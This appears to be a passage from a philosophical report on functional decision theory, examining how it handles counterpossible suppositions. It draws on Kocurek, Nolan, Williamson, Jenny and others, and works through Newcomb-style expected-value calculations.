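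We have no reason to think that she would have run a different algorithm if you had, because her species worked out its theory without any contact with yours. Her choice therefore stays fixed when you suppose that yours is different. You gain $1,000 by defecting whatever she does, so on the contingent reading you should defect.

Suppose an engineer installed the same program in you and your twin. If yours had been different, the engineer might have written a different program for both of you, or might have made a mistake while installing yours. Intervening on your algorithm alone leaves your twin's unchanged. The shared history could lead to cooperation only if you intervened on the engineer's program, and in the case of the two species there is no engineer.

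Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate mere correlation with two calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, that both happen to be pink. If someone had bought a green calculator for Paris, the one in Tokyo would still have been pink, so neither colour depends on the other. But if someone had bought a faulty calculator for Paris, one that subtracts when you press "plus", the one in Tokyo would still have added. By this test, it is as much a coincidence that both calculators add as that both are pink. To avoid this conclusion, you have to suppose that addition itself gives a different answer, which is impossible.

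Yudkowsky and Soares object that imagining another function isn't enough, because the predictor forecasts the output of your actual function, d. This holds only if she would have modelled d whatever you were like. But a predictor who studies you would have modelled a different function if you had run one. The objection does hold for the independent twin, who runs d for her own reasons and would still have run it if you had run something else.

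Yudkowsky and Soares also describe their theory in terms of types and tokens. The word "banana" contains one letter "a" if you count types and three if you count tokens. A CDT agent intervenes on a token, her own act. An FDT agent intervenes on the type, so every computation of the same function changes with hers. Someone who supposes that she had a different algorithm also changes only a token, but earlier than a CDT agent would, so the forecast changes but the independent twin's choice doesn't.

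Schwarz would welcome this restriction. In a case he calls Procreation, you are sure that having children would make you miserable, but you would rather exist miserably than not exist. You have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against having children, you might well not exist, so FDT recommends having them. On the contingent reading, FDT recommends against having them, because your father's algorithm would have been the same even if yours had been different. But a defender of FDT who accepts this result can hardly insist on cooperating with the independent twin, because in both cases the only link between your choice and the other person's is that you both follow the same theory.

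### Conditioning on your own algorithm

An agent who is unsure which algorithm she runs could ask what she would expect if she learned that her algorithm returns cooperation, rather than what would have happened if it had. This simpler calculation replaces imaging with ordinary conditional probability, P(s | δ̂(Δ) = a). She would also learn that her twin cooperates, however the twin came to run the same algorithm, so she cooperates.

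Yudkowsky and Soares mention that some functional decision theorists hope for an evidential version of FDT along these lines, but they don't adopt it themselves because nobody has defined probabilities conditional on a false mathematical statement. The contingent reading removes that obstacle, because the agent conditions on something that could be true.

The gene case of Bentham's Bulldog illustrates the problem. Suppose half of all people have the gene, 99% of those with it have algorithms that return two-boxing, and 99% of those without it have algorithms that return one-boxing. The predictor fills the box for people who lack the gene. If you condition on your algorithm returning one-boxing, the probability that you lack the gene rises from 0.5 to 0.99, so one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. With imaging, the probability stays at 0.5, so one-boxing is worth $500,000 and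 two-boxing $501,000. FDT's defenders want the imaging answer, since your algorithm has no effect on your genes.

The conditional version is what Bentham's Bulldog calls "updateless EDT". It differs from ordinary EDT when you have already seen something relevant. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor has put in the million only if she expects you to leave the $1,000 behind when you see that both boxes are full. If an EDT agent sees the million, she takes both boxes, since her choice gives her no further evidence about their contents. An updateless agent asks which choice she would have preferred, before looking, to learn that she would make. She compares an expected payoff of about $990,000 for taking one box with $11,000 for taking both, and takes one. FDT gives the same advice here, but updateless EDT, like ordinary EDT, can't ignore the gene.

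On the contingent reading, the verdict therefore depends on how the agent calculates. The imaging column is based on the assumption that the supposed difference began before the forecast.

| Case | FDT | Different algorithm, by imaging | Different algorithm, by conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb, predictor models your reasoning | one box | one box | one box |
| Smoking lesion | smoke | smoke | abstain |
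| Newcomb, predictor checks a gene | two boxes | two boxes | one box |
| Prisoner's dilemma, independent twin | cooperate | defect | cooperate |

Neither method reproduces all of FDT's verdicts. An agent could image in some cases and condition in others, but she would then need a rule for deciding which correlations to keep, and FDT already lacked such a rule.

### What the contingent reading achieves

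Imaging on a different algorithm does better than the earlier proposals when the predictor is not a copy of the agent. Suppose the predictor relies on a long interview and your past choices. Whether she would have noticed if you had been a two-boxer is an ordinary causal question about how good her evidence is. You could investigate it by watching her interview people whose habits you know, or by training someone to think differently and sending them to her. Now suppose she relies only on whether you are Scottish. You would still have been Scottish if you had been a two-boxer, so her forecast would have been the same and you should take both boxes. In neither case does the agent have to compare two algorithms for similarity or decide what one function would return if another returned something impossible.

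This version differs from CDT, since it recommends one-boxing, but a causal decision theorist can accept every counterfactual it uses. She can agree that if she had been a one-boxer on Monday, she would probably have been rich, while denying that this gives her a reason to leave $1,000 behind on Friday. Kocurek's slogan for FDT is "be the kind of agent it would be best to be", and on the contingent reading this is close to a literal statement of the theory. Schwarz points out that FDT closely resembles two older proposals, Justin Fisher's "disposition-based decision theory" and the one in David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement*. The contingent reading brings FDT even closer to Fisher's theory. Read this way, FDT is a clear theory about which dispositions are good to have. But in the blackmail case, an agent who has already received the threat can still ask whether to pay now, even if she agrees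 that it would have been better to be someone who refuses.

Yudkowsky and Soares therefore have a reason to insist on "this very decision process", whether or not it was their own reason. Without that phrase, FDT no longer covers the case of the independent twin.

### When the description becomes a name

Kocurek identifies a condition under which the contingent reading gives no escape from the impossible one. He calls it Counterfactual Robustness. In the report's notation, it requires that for each option a:

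P(δ̂ = δ ‖ δ̂(Δ) = a) = P(δ̂ = δ ‖ δ(Δ) = a) = 1

The agent is certain that if her algorithm returned a, it would still be δ, the one she actually runs. She is also certain that if δ returned a, she would still be running δ.

It follows that the two readings give the same numbers. Let A be "my algorithm returns a" and B be "δ returns a".

1. If the agent supposes A, she is certain of A.
2. By Robustness, she is also certain, on that supposition, that her algorithm is δ.
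3. She can therefore replace "my algorithm" with "δ", so supposing A makes her certain of B.
4. The same steps in reverse show that supposing B makes her certain of A.
5. If each supposition makes the other certain, everything else has the same probability under both.

Kocurek considers step 5 and the replacement in step 3 modest assumptions in this setting. He also assumes that imaging yields genuine probabilities. Given these assumptions, the agent gains nothing by using the description, since at least one of the outputs she compares is impossible for δ.

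Kocurek thinks few people satisfy the condition. If you had decided differently about a job, you would probably have been thinking differently. He allows for exceptions, such as someone who discovers her decision algorithm after years of therapy or a series of brain scans, or a decision theorist so convinced of a theory that she is certain she would use it whatever it recommended. He considers the condition more reasonable for artificial agents, which may have access to their own source code. Soares and Fallenstein had such agents in mind when they worked on FDT's predecessor.

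I don't think access to source code is enough. A program that has read its own code can be certain that it runs δ, but robustness concerns what would be true if its output were different. You can be certain that you took the train this morning and also that you would have driven if there had been a strike. In the same way, the program can be certain that it runs δ and also that somebody would have installed different code if it had returned two-boxing. The convinced decision theorist is a better example, because her commitment covers cases where her theory recommends something else. A machine would need a reason to believe that its code would have been the same whatever it returned, and such a reason is hard to find when the code determines what it returns.

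Even a machine that knows its code may be free to use the contingent reading, but a defender who wants the machine to cooperate with an independent twin still has to deal with the impossible supposition.

### Worlds that could not have been

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) accepts the impossible supposition and calls counterfactual reasoning a conceptual tool. Before the agent chooses, it may seem conceptually possible to her that her function returns something it can't, and the paper expresses the hope that she can derive what would follow. An obvious way to support this hope is to add impossible worlds to the standard account of counterfactuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* gives one definition: if possible worlds are ways things could have been, impossible worlds are ways things could not have been.

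Nolan (1997), in *Impossible Worlds*, keeps the nearest-worlds rule for counterfactuals but lets some of the worlds be impossible. For every proposition that can't be true, he accepts a world where it is true. His main example is Thomas Hobbes, who tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass, which is impossible. It seems true that if Hobbes had secretly succeeded, sick children in the mountains of South America would not have cared, but false that everything would have been true. There is a world where every proposition is true, but it is much less like ours than a world where Hobbes succeeds and little else changes.

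Accepting such worlds needn't commit anyone to real contradictions. Most philosophers think of worlds as representations, such as sets of sentences, and a set of sentences can include a contradiction without making it true. Lewis, however, thought of possible worlds as universes as real as ours, and an impossible universe of that kind would literally contain round squares.

Nolan also argues against weakening logic to make room for impossibilities, as a relevance logician might propose. If every impossibility is true in some world, then there is a world where "A and B" is true although A and B are both false. A logic that held in every world would therefore have hardly any rules. He keeps classical logic to work out what follows from what, and uses the nearest impossible worlds to work out what would be true if something impossible were true.

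This lets FDT count some counterpossibles as false without relevance logic, but the agent needs to know which impossible worlds are nearest. Suppose she in fact takes one box and finds the million. There are two impossible worlds to compare, and δ returns two-boxing in both. In the first, the predictor forecasts two-boxing and the opaque box is empty. In the second, the predictor still forecasts one-boxing and the box is full. The first world preserves the connection between the function and the forecast, while the second preserves everything that happened before the agent chose. FDT requires the first to be nearer, whereas CDT's usual preference for keeping the past fixed favours the second. Nolan takes nearness to be similarity in the relevant respects and relies on our implicit grasp of which respects are relevant. That works for Hobbes and the children, where nobody disagrees about what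 to keep fixed, but causal and functional decision theorists disagree about what to keep fixed in Newcomb's problem.

Schwarz raises a related worry about how much of the function should change. If the agent supposes that δ returns two-boxing when the clear box holds $1,000, she must also settle whether its output changes when the box holds $1,001, or when a blackmailer demands payment. If its other outputs change too, she may choose an act because of the advantages of a different act in another situation. If they don't, she has to imagine a function that treats one amount differently from nearly identical amounts.

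Nolan's paper also contains a principle that makes things harder for FDT. According to this principle, the Strangeness of Impossibility, every possible world is nearer to ours than any impossible one. As Kocurek notes, Counterfactual Robustness violates it. In some possible worlds, the agent has a different algorithm, one that returns two-boxing. If possible worlds are always nearer, these are the worlds to consider when she supposes that her algorithm returns two-boxing, and Robustness fails. Philosophers who accept impossible worlds disagree about the principle. If it is true, an agent who thinks of her function by description returns to the contingent reading and defects against the independent twin.

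Kocurek suspects that no single ordering of worlds will suit every case and suggests developing orderings for particular applications. Artificial agents might learn, by ordinary machine learning, which orderings earn them the most in typical situations. This could work for some of the test cases. Training changes a machine's algorithm but nothing that plays the role of the lesion, so a machine rewarded for its results would probably learn to smoke, and to take one box when the predictor examines the trained machine. In the twin case, the result would depend on whether the trainer changed both machines together or one at a time, so the trainer would in effect be choosing which connections the machine learns to preserve. Kocurek himself says it would be more satisfying to have an account of how agents should assess the probability of a counterpossible.

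### Do the probabilities still add up?

Even with the right ordering, the numbers may not be probabilities. Schwarz points out that an agent who supposes that δ returns two-boxing is presumably still certain of the axioms of arithmetic, since if she doubted that 0 and 1 are different, we couldn't tell what else she would believe. But those axioms, together with the definition of δ, entail that δ returns one-boxing. A classical probability function can't give a statement a lower probability than something that entails it, so "δ returns one-boxing" should also have probability 1.

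The problem is simplest when the agent supposes an outright contradiction, "A and not A". She gives this probability 1, so she must give A and "not A" probability 1 each. But the probability of "not A" should be 1 minus the probability of A, which is 0. FDT risks giving probability 1 to both "the box is full" and "the box is empty". Two-boxing would then be worth $1,001,000 + $1,000 = $1,002,000, more than the two boxes could contain.

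Kocurek replies that the objection runs together two meanings of "not" and "and". One belongs to the agent whose beliefs we are describing, and the other to the theorist who describes them. He compares an intuitionist, a logician who doesn't accept "A or not A" for every A. We can describe her beliefs with ordinary probabilities as long as we don't confuse her "not" with ours. Kocurek therefore writes ¬ and ∧ for the agent's "not" and "and", and − and ∩ for the theorist's. At an impossible world, A and ¬A can both be true. But −A is true there only if A is not, so A and −A are never true together. After the agent supposes A ∧ ¬A, both of these hold:

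P*(A ∧ ¬A) = 1

P*(A ∩ −A) = 0

The usual axioms govern the theorist's symbols, so nothing violates them.

The same approach works for arithmetic. If δ in fact returns one-boxing and the agent supposes that it returns two-boxing, she can divide all her probability between two impossible worlds where the axioms of arithmetic are true and δ returns two-boxing. She gives 0.99 to the world where the box is empty and 0.01 to the one where it is full. Two-boxing is then worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000, as FDT requires. The axioms have probability 1 and "δ returns one-boxing" has probability 0. To the theorist, this is no stranger than giving different probabilities to any two sentences that are true at different worlds.

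This answers the charge that the calculation must be incoherent, but it makes coherence very easy to achieve. If the agent swaps the two probabilities, they still add up to 1, and two-boxing is worth $991,000. The reply gives no reason to prefer the first assignment to the second. The agent also has to leave out worlds where the box is both full and empty, or decide what they are worth to her, because the theorist's symbols can describe such worlds but don't give them payoffs.

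Schwarz's objection also concerned a representation theorem, a proof that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if she were maximising expected value. Yudkowsky and Soares say that James Joyce's theorem for CDT also covers FDT. Schwarz doubts this, partly because the theorem assumes that an agent's probabilities remain coherent when she supposes something. Kocurek's reply may help with that doubt, but it doesn't help with Schwarz's other one. The theorem also requires that, under the supposition of an act, the agent is certain that she performs it. Under the supposition that an FDT agent's function refuses blackmail, she probably receives no threat and so has nothing to refuse.

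### Changing what the words mean

Kocurek's distinction between the agent's words and the theorist's leads to a different account of counterpossibles, which he developed with Ethan Jerzak. In 2006, astronomers redefined "planet" so that Pluto no longer counted as one. Someone defending the decision might say, "If Pluto were a planet, Ceres and Eris would be planets too." This is false if it means that a change in Pluto's orbit would have changed the orbits of Ceres and Eris, but true if it means that a definition broad enough to include Pluto would also include them. In *Counterlogicals as Counterconventionals*, Kocurek and Jerzak call the second reading counterconventional because it changes the conventions for describing the world but not the world itself.

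Some counterfactuals change both the facts and the meanings of words. In one of Kocurek and Jerzak's examples, if Pluto were a planet, astronomers would have far too many planets to follow. For this to be true, "planet" needs a broader definition, and astronomers have to be busier than they are. Kocurek and Jerzak therefore evaluate sentences at pairs of a world and a set of conventions that assigns meanings to words. "If A were so, B would be so" is true if B is true at all the selected pairs where A is true.

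Kocurek, Jerzak and Rudolph (2020) argue in *Against Conventional Wisdom* that some expressions shift linguistic conventions. They reject the objection, which many philosophers would make, that we always describe imaginary situations in our own language, even if people in them speak differently. Kocurek and Jerzak extend the idea to logical words. The continuum hypothesis is a claim about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms neither prove nor refute. "If intuitionistic logic were correct, the continuum hypothesis would be either true or not true" seems false to many people. On Kocurek and Jerzak's account, this conditional is false only if "or" and "not" take on the meanings that intuitionists give them. With their classical meanings, it is trivially true, so vacuists are right about that reading.

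The account doesn't need impossible worlds, but it produces the same logic as they do for simple counterfactual sentences. The two approaches differ in richer languages. In *Hyperlogic*, Kocurek argues that impossible worlds face serious problems when a language can generalise over all propositions, as it must to state a law of logic. He also thinks changes of meaning explain how we know which counterpossibles are true, because we are good at reasoning with unfamiliar definitions. To evaluate a counterpossible, we look for pairs that make the if-clause true and check whether the then-clause is true at them.

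One way to make "6288 + 1048 = 5240" true is to let "+" mean subtraction. If only the meaning of "+" changes, both calculators still show 7336, because the change doesn't affect their circuits. If we also suppose a world whose manufacturers use "+" for subtraction, both calculators show 5240.

In the same way, the FDT agent can make "δ returns two-boxing" true by letting δ name a different function. If she changes nothing else, the predictor has still forecast one-boxing and the million is still in the box. To get FDT's verdict, she also has to consider a world where she and the predictor's model both run the function that δ now names. She can do this by keeping the sentence "the predictor's model runs δ" true while changing what δ means.

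This method also works for the independent twin. If the sentence "my twin and I both run δ" stays true, the twin's function changes along with the agent's, however the twin came to have it. The agent compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and cooperates, which she didn't do when she imagined a different algorithm only for herself.

But she could also keep other sentences true. In the smoking lesion, if she keeps "people smoke exactly when they have the lesion", then she has the lesion if δ returns "smoke", so she abstains. She gets EDT's verdicts by keeping every reliable correlation, and CDT's by keeping the whole past. To get FDT's verdicts, she has to keep the sentence about the twin and give up the one about the lesion, although both are true. The same question arises when a predictor runs a function σ that is only similar to δ. The agent can change the meaning of δ alone, which leaves the forecast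 the same, or she can change the meaning of both, but then she has to decide how σ changes.

The supposition may also no longer be the one FDT needed. At the pairs she considers, the worlds are possible, and two agents run a different function from the one they actually run. She could have described the same worlds without changing any meanings, by supposing that "the function my twin and I both run" returns "defect". That is a contingent supposition with a broader description. It gives the right verdict because the description keeps the twins matched, but she could equally well have chosen a description that matched the agent with the lesion.

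W. V. Quine complained that people who reject a law of logic are only changing the subject. Kocurek and Jerzak reply that disputes about logic are about which meanings to adopt, so proposing a new meaning doesn't change the subject. This is plausible for logicians, but an agent facing two boxes wants to know how much money she would get, not which meanings to adopt.

Kocurek doesn't claim to have a complete theory. A great many interpretations are possible, and people consider only a few reasonable ones. Which ones count as reasonable depends on the context, and he accepts that "in a sense" the problem of counterpossibles remains. In the Pluto case, the astronomers had published a definition and everyone knew what the alternative was. Nobody has said which reinterpretations of δ are reasonable, or how to weigh them when the predictor is right only 99% of the time.

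He also sets aside whether FDT's recommendations are correct. In the transparent-box version, he finds it intuitive to take both boxes when you can see the million. Someone can accept his account of counterpossibles, agree that the million would probably be missing if her function returned two-boxing, and still take both boxes because she can see the million.

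## Williamson's view that counterpossibles only seem informative

The philosopher Timothy Williamson argues that no counterpossibles are false, whereas the accounts based on impossible worlds and changed meanings allow some to be. In his view, many seem false because we judge conditionals by a rule of thumb that stops working when the if-clause is impossible. If he is right, FDT's formula gives bad advice even in Newcomb's problem. An FDT agent could still try to decide by the rule of thumb without believing all the judgments it produces.

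### Why every counterpossible would be true

Vacuism follows from Stalnaker's and Lewis's account of counterfactuals, but Williamson argues in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics* that it doesn't depend on the details of their account. Suppose that the truth of "if A were so, B would be so" depends only on which possible worlds make A true and on whether B is true in those worlds. If no possible world makes A true, B can't affect whether the conditional is true, so all counterpossibles have the same truth value. "If A were so, A would be so" is surely true, so all counterpossibles are true.

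He also appeals to mathematical practice. Let p! be the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to p. To explain why there is no largest prime, you can say that if p were the largest prime, p! + 1 would be prime, because no prime up to p divides it. You can also say that if p were the largest prime, p! + 1 would be composite, because it is larger than p. These two counterpossibles have contradictory then-clauses, and mathematicians accept both. Anyone who evaluates counterpossibles at impossible worlds where such deductions fail has to explain why the mathematicians are right.

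Williamson accepts that counterpossibles can be informative. Suppose you are unsure whether Plato was Socrates, and someone you trust tells you that if he had been, 2 + 2 would have been 5. You learn that Plato couldn't have been Socrates. But Williamson considers the contrast between counterpossibles that seem true and ones that seem false to be an illusion. FDT needs that contrast, because the agent has to treat "if δ returned two-boxing, the box would be empty" differently from "if δ returned two-boxing, the box would be full".

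Another of his arguments would be a problem for FDT even without vacuism. In an ordinary counterfactual, it makes no difference which name you use for a thing. If a rocket would have hit Hesperus, it would have hit Phosphorus, since both are Venus. Williamson thinks counterpossibles should work the same way. But if δ returns 1 for one-boxing, "δ(Δ)" and "1" are two names for the same number. Supposing that δ(Δ) is 2 would then mean supposing that 1 is 2, the equation that implied every other equation in Meyer's relevant arithmetic.

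### The rule of thumb

Williamson calls the rule the suppositional procedure. To assess "if A were so, B would be so", you suppose A and assess B within that supposition. You then take the same attitude to the whole conditional as you took to B. Willer's *Suppose and Tell*, a review of Williamson's 2020 book of the same name, notes that this is essentially a proposal of Frank Ramsey's, published in 1931. Philosophers have usually tried to find a meaning for "if" that makes the procedure correct. Williamson instead regards the procedure as a heuristic, a quick method that usually gives the right answer.

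The procedure leads to a simpler rule, in which A > B is again the counterfactual:

If you accept one of A > B and A > not-B, reject the other.

If you start from a truth, this rule never leads you to an error when A is possible. But according to vacuism, both conditionals are true when A is impossible, so following the rule means rejecting a true one.

For example, "if 289 were divisible by 3, 290 would be too" seems false. You suppose that 3 divides 289, remember that it never divides two numbers in a row, and conclude that it doesn't divide 290. But you could also reason that since 3 divides 288, if it divided 289 too it would divide their difference, 1, and therefore every whole number, including 290. This argument is just as good but takes longer to find. Williamson describes the heuristic as a race between contradictory conclusions, where we accept the first one we reach and stop looking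 for the other. He thinks people who believe in impossible worlds mistake the order in which we reach the conclusions for a fact about which worlds are nearest.

### How it leads to inconsistency

In a chapter of his book, *Consequences of the Suppositional Rule*, Williamson argues that the procedure is inconsistent in several ways. One short derivation goes like this:

1. On the supposition "P and not P", you accept P, and you also accept "not P".
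2. By the procedure, you accept "if P and not P, then P".
3. Accepting "not P" on a supposition means rejecting P on that supposition. By the procedure, you reject "if P and not P, then P".
4. You have now accepted and rejected the same conditional.

Mathematicians also override the procedure. Supposing that p is the largest prime, they derive that p! + 1 is both prime and composite, which they reject as absurd. They still accept the conditional "if p were the largest prime, p! + 1 would be both prime and composite", because it summarizes their proof.

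Some critics blame step 3 rather than the procedure. *Suppositional Attitudes and the Reliability of Heuristics for Assessing Conditionals* (2022) traces the inconsistency to assumptions about what rejecting something on a supposition involves, and blocks it by changing them. Torza (2026), in *Does Williamson's Suppositional Heuristic Have a Problem with Counterpossibles?*, argues that we don't always follow the simpler rule. Williamson defines a necessary truth as one that would hold whatever were the case. To judge that Hesperus is necessarily Phosphorus, you would therefore have to accept that Hesperus would be Phosphorus even if it were not. But you already accept that if it were not Phosphorus, it would not be Phosphorus, so by the rule you must reject the claim that it would be. The same argument works for every statement, so nobody who followed the rule would judge anything necessary.

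Torza proposes narrowing the heuristic so that we refuse to accept contradictory conclusions only when the supposition is consistent. Someone who supposes that a figure is a round square would then accept both that it is round and that it is square. With this change, the heuristic no longer leads anyone to reject a true counterpossible, even if vacuism is correct. The change helps Williamson's wider project of explaining how we know what is necessary, but FDT still needs a reason to reject one of the two conditionals about the box.

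### Newcomb's problem under vacuism

Vacuism has a strange effect on FDT's formula, as the following calculation, which is not a published result, illustrates. Suppose P(s ‖ δ(Δ) = a) is the agent's probability for the conditional "if δ returned a, s would be the case". Let q be her credence that δ returns one-boxing, and suppose as before that the predictor is right 99% of the time.

Take the conditional "if δ returned one-boxing, the box would be full". If δ does return one-boxing, the if-clause is true, so the conditional is true just in case the box is full, which has probability 0.99. If δ returns two-boxing, the if-clause is impossible and the conditional is true whatever the box contains. Its probability is therefore 0.99q + (1 − q). The same reasoning gives all four weights:

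P(full ‖ one-boxing) = 0.99q + (1 − q) = 1 − 0.01q

P(empty ‖ one-boxing) = 0.01q + (1 − q) = 1 − 0.99q

P(full ‖ two-boxing) = 0.01(1 − q) + q = 0.01 + 0.99q

P(empty ‖ two-boxing) = 0.99(1 − q) + q = 0.99 + 0.01q

The weights for one-boxing sum to 2 − q and those for two-boxing to 1 + q. Both sums exceed 1 unless she is certain what she will do, and then one of them still does. Multiplying by the payoffs gives:

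One-boxing: (1 − 0.01q) × $1,000,000 = $1,000,000 − $10,000q

Two-boxing: (0.01 + 0.99q) × $1,001,000 + (0.99 + 0.01q) × $1,000 = $11,000 + $991,000q

The scores are equal when q = 989/1001, or about 0.988. Above that, the formula recommends taking both boxes.

| Credence that she will one-box | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000,000 | $11,000 |
| 0.5 | $995,000 | $506,500 |
| 0.95 | $990,500 | $952,450 |
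| 1 | $990,000 | $1,002,000 |

The advice flips because, when she is certain not to take an option, the formula gives full weight to both possible contents of the box, so the option's score is the sum of its possible payoffs. For two-boxing, that is the same impossible $1,002,000 that Schwarz's objection led to. The flip affects the agent that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, who knows she follows FDT and is nearly certain that she will take one box. With an exact twin, the formula likewise stops recommending cooperation once she is more than about 99.8% sure that she will cooperate.

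The value of q at which the advice flips also changes if she measures her payoffs from a different starting point. Adding the same amount to every payoff shouldn't affect a decision, and it doesn't when the weights for each option sum to 1. Here the weights don't sum to 1, so the added amount matters. If she includes $1,000,000 that she already has in the bank, the advice flips at about 0.663. If she counts each payoff as a gain or loss relative to $1,000,000, she should take both boxes when q is below about 0.011 and one box when it is above.

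She could divide the weights for each option by their sum, and she should then one-box at every value of q. But then the answer depends on how finely she splits the possibilities. Suppose she is certain to one-box and splits "full" into a hundred states according to who packed the money. Under two-boxing, each of these states gets the same weight as "empty", so two-boxing is worth about $991,099 and she should take both boxes.

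A vacuist can refuse to do any of these calculations. Williamson points out that if a supposition is true in no possibility, a statement and its negation would both have probability 1 given that supposition, which breaks the rules of probability. He concludes that such conditional probabilities don't exist. If he is right, FDT's formula has no value for at least one option.

### Counterpossibles in computability theory

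The strongest evidence that some counterpossibles are false may come from mathematics, the field that Williamson relies on. Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, discusses three problems that no algorithm can solve. The validity problem is to determine which sentences of basic formal logic are logically valid. The halting problem is to determine which computer programs eventually stop. The problem of arithmetical truth is to determine which sentences about whole numbers are true. He compares these conditionals:

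- If the validity problem were algorithmically decidable, the halting problem would be too.
- If the validity problem were algorithmically decidable, arithmetical truth would be too.

The first conditional is true and the second is false, according to the theory of relative computability, which studies what problems you could solve if you had a solution to a given problem. Algorithms are abstract objects, so if there is no algorithm for the validity problem, there couldn't have been one. Both conditionals are therefore counterpossibles. If both were true, a solution to any unsolvable problem would count as yielding a solution to every other, and the theory would have nothing left to study. Jenny thinks philosophers should be humble enough not to accept an argument with that consequence for an established science.

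A vacuist can reply that the conditionals are shorthand for something else, such as the standard formal definition, which uses an oracle. An oracle is an imaginary device that a computer can consult for the correct answers to one problem. A computer with an oracle for the validity problem can solve the halting problem but can't determine arithmetical truth. Jenny agrees that this definition draws the right distinctions but argues that mathematicians needed the counterfactuals to understand what they were defining. In his textbook, which trained a generation of researchers, Hartley Rogers rejects a narrower definition because it doesn't match the intuitive notion, which he explains with a counterfactual.

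Other paraphrases have the wrong truth value. One replaces "if this problem were decidable" with "if the laws of nature allowed a machine that could decide it". A machine that took one minute for its first step, and half as long for each step as for the one before, would complete infinitely many steps in two minutes. It could solve any problem whose positive cases an ordinary computer can list one by one. But for some pairs of such problems, a method for solving either one would not yield a method for solving the other. Laws of nature that allowed a machine for one would presumably also allow a machine for the other, so the paraphrase would make true the false claim that if one were decidable, the other would be too.

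Jenny also gives a theory of when these counterfactuals are true, in which levels of computational difficulty play the role of worlds. He offers it partly in answer to Williamson's suggestion that a heuristic misleads us, since vacuism is harder to defend if there is a workable alternative. But the theorems can be stated with oracles alone, and a vacuist could say that the heuristic led Rogers to the right definition even though both conditionals are strictly true. Jenny therefore makes a stronger case that people need counterpossibles to learn and understand computability theory than that the proofs need them.

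Even if Jenny is right, his account doesn't carry over to FDT. An oracle gives correct answers, so supposing that the validity problem is decidable doesn't change which sentences are valid. An FDT agent, however, supposes that δ gives an answer it doesn't give. The agent also can't use Jenny's hierarchy to work out how the predictor's program would respond, because her function and that program are both computable and so belong to the same lowest level.

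### Are the judgements mistaken?

In *Williamson on counterpossibles*, Berto and his co-authors defend the ordinary judgements. Their main reply is that context determines which facts we hold fixed. In a proof about primes, we hold the rest of arithmetic fixed, so both conditionals about p! + 1 are true. We may not hold it fixed in other conversations.

They apply this to the pupil who answered "11" when asked for 5 + 7. Williamson had argued that if 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and so on down until 0 would be 1. The pupil gave 0 right answers, so he would have given 1, and he would have got the sum right. But to follow this argument, you have to keep the rules for subtracting 1 from both sides while supposing that addition works differently. To conclude that he would have got the sum wrong, you only have to keep the facts that he said "11" and that 11 is not 13.

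Williamson objects that anyone could dismiss any valid argument by appealing to context. He also notes that the proof about primes remains convincing even after its supposition has become clearly untenable, which is when we would expect the context to change. The appeal to context is still plausible for the pupil, where holding less fixed gives the answer nearly everyone accepts. It is less useful for FDT, because one-boxers let the forecast vary and two-boxers hold it fixed. If context settles what to hold fixed, each side may be right in its own context, and the agent still has to choose whether to take one box or two.

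*Williamson on counterpossibles* also claims that the heuristic makes wrong predictions. "If it were raining and not raining, it would be raining" and "if it were raining and not raining, it would not be raining" both seem true, though under the rule we should reject one of them. If we replace the then-clauses with "it would be Tuesday" and "it would not be Tuesday", both conditionals seem false, though under the rule we can reject one only after accepting the other. These examples count against the simpler rule as a complete account of our judgements. They are less of a problem for the suppositional procedure, since someone who supposes a contradiction about the weather might well accept both that it is raining and that it isn't, and have no reason to accept anything about the day of the week.

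The same paper goes too far in calling the heuristic ad hoc on the grounds that the only evidence for it is the judgements it was meant to explain away. Williamson cites psychological experiments in which people treated conditionals with the same if-clause and contradictory then-clauses as inconsistent. So people probably do use something like the heuristic, but whether its verdicts are wrong when the if-clause is impossible still depends on the arguments for vacuism.

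### Deciding by the heuristic anyway

An agent could accept vacuism and still decide as FDT recommends. She would suppose that δ returns two-boxing, notice that the predictor models her reasoning, and conclude that the box is probably empty. She would then give weight 0.99 to "empty" and 0.01 to "full", so two-boxing would be worth $11,000. If she doesn't treat these weights as the probabilities of conditionals, they aren't affected by the conditionals all being true, and her advice no longer flips.

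But she has to stop reasoning at the right moment. She reaches "empty" first if she starts from the link between her function and the forecast. If she starts instead from what she knows about herself, she may reason that she is a one-boxer, that the predictor will have seen this, and that the box is therefore full. The proof-searching agent in the five-and-ten problem likewise lost $5 by acting on the first proof it found. An FDT agent who uses this heuristic needs instructions on where to start, which the arrows in Yudkowsky and Soares's graph were meant to provide.

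The heuristic may not give independent advice. *Conditionals, Supposition, and Euthyphro* (Nolan 2022) develops an alternative on which the conditionals we already accept guide what we add to a supposition. On that view, the FDT agent concludes that the box would be empty because she already thinks the forecast would match her function. A two-boxer who already thinks the forecast would stay the same can reach the opposite conclusion with the same heuristic.

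An agent who knows what δ returns knows that her other supposition is inconsistent. If people follow Torza's version of the heuristic, accepting "the box would be empty" under that supposition gives her no reason to reject "the box would be full". She would have to follow the cruder rule deliberately to keep her weights summing to 1.

A vacuist also can't defend the agent's weights as accurate. Williamson says that counterpossibles cause trouble when the heuristic leads us to reject them, not when it leads us to accept them. The agent is right to accept that the box would be empty if δ returned two-boxing. But two-boxing scores badly only because she gives so little weight to the box being full, and a vacuist counts it as equally true that the box would be full if δ returned two-boxing. A vacuist could point out that agents who use these weights tend to become rich, but that is a practical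 argument for deciding this way, and it doesn't depend on what would have happened.

She would therefore keep FDT's calculations but give up the claim that they describe what would have happened. She would also have to drop Yudkowsky and Soares's complaint that CDT agents imagine "malformed" scenarios, unless she could find a standard other than truth for judging those scenarios. Willer criticises Williamson for separating the meaning of conditionals too far from how people use them, though he finds the gap smaller for counterfactuals than for other conditionals. This agent would have to accept that gap, since she would affirm that the box would be full and then act as if it would almost certainly be empty.

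With the right instructions, the heuristic gives every verdict in FDT's column. When people imagine smoking, they normally leave the lesion as it was, and they can do the same with the gene. They can also imagine the forecast and the twin's choice changing with the function. But the forecast, like the lesion, is in the past, and the heuristic doesn't determine which of them should change. So the agent can end up with EDT's or CDT's verdicts instead, as she could with relevance logic.

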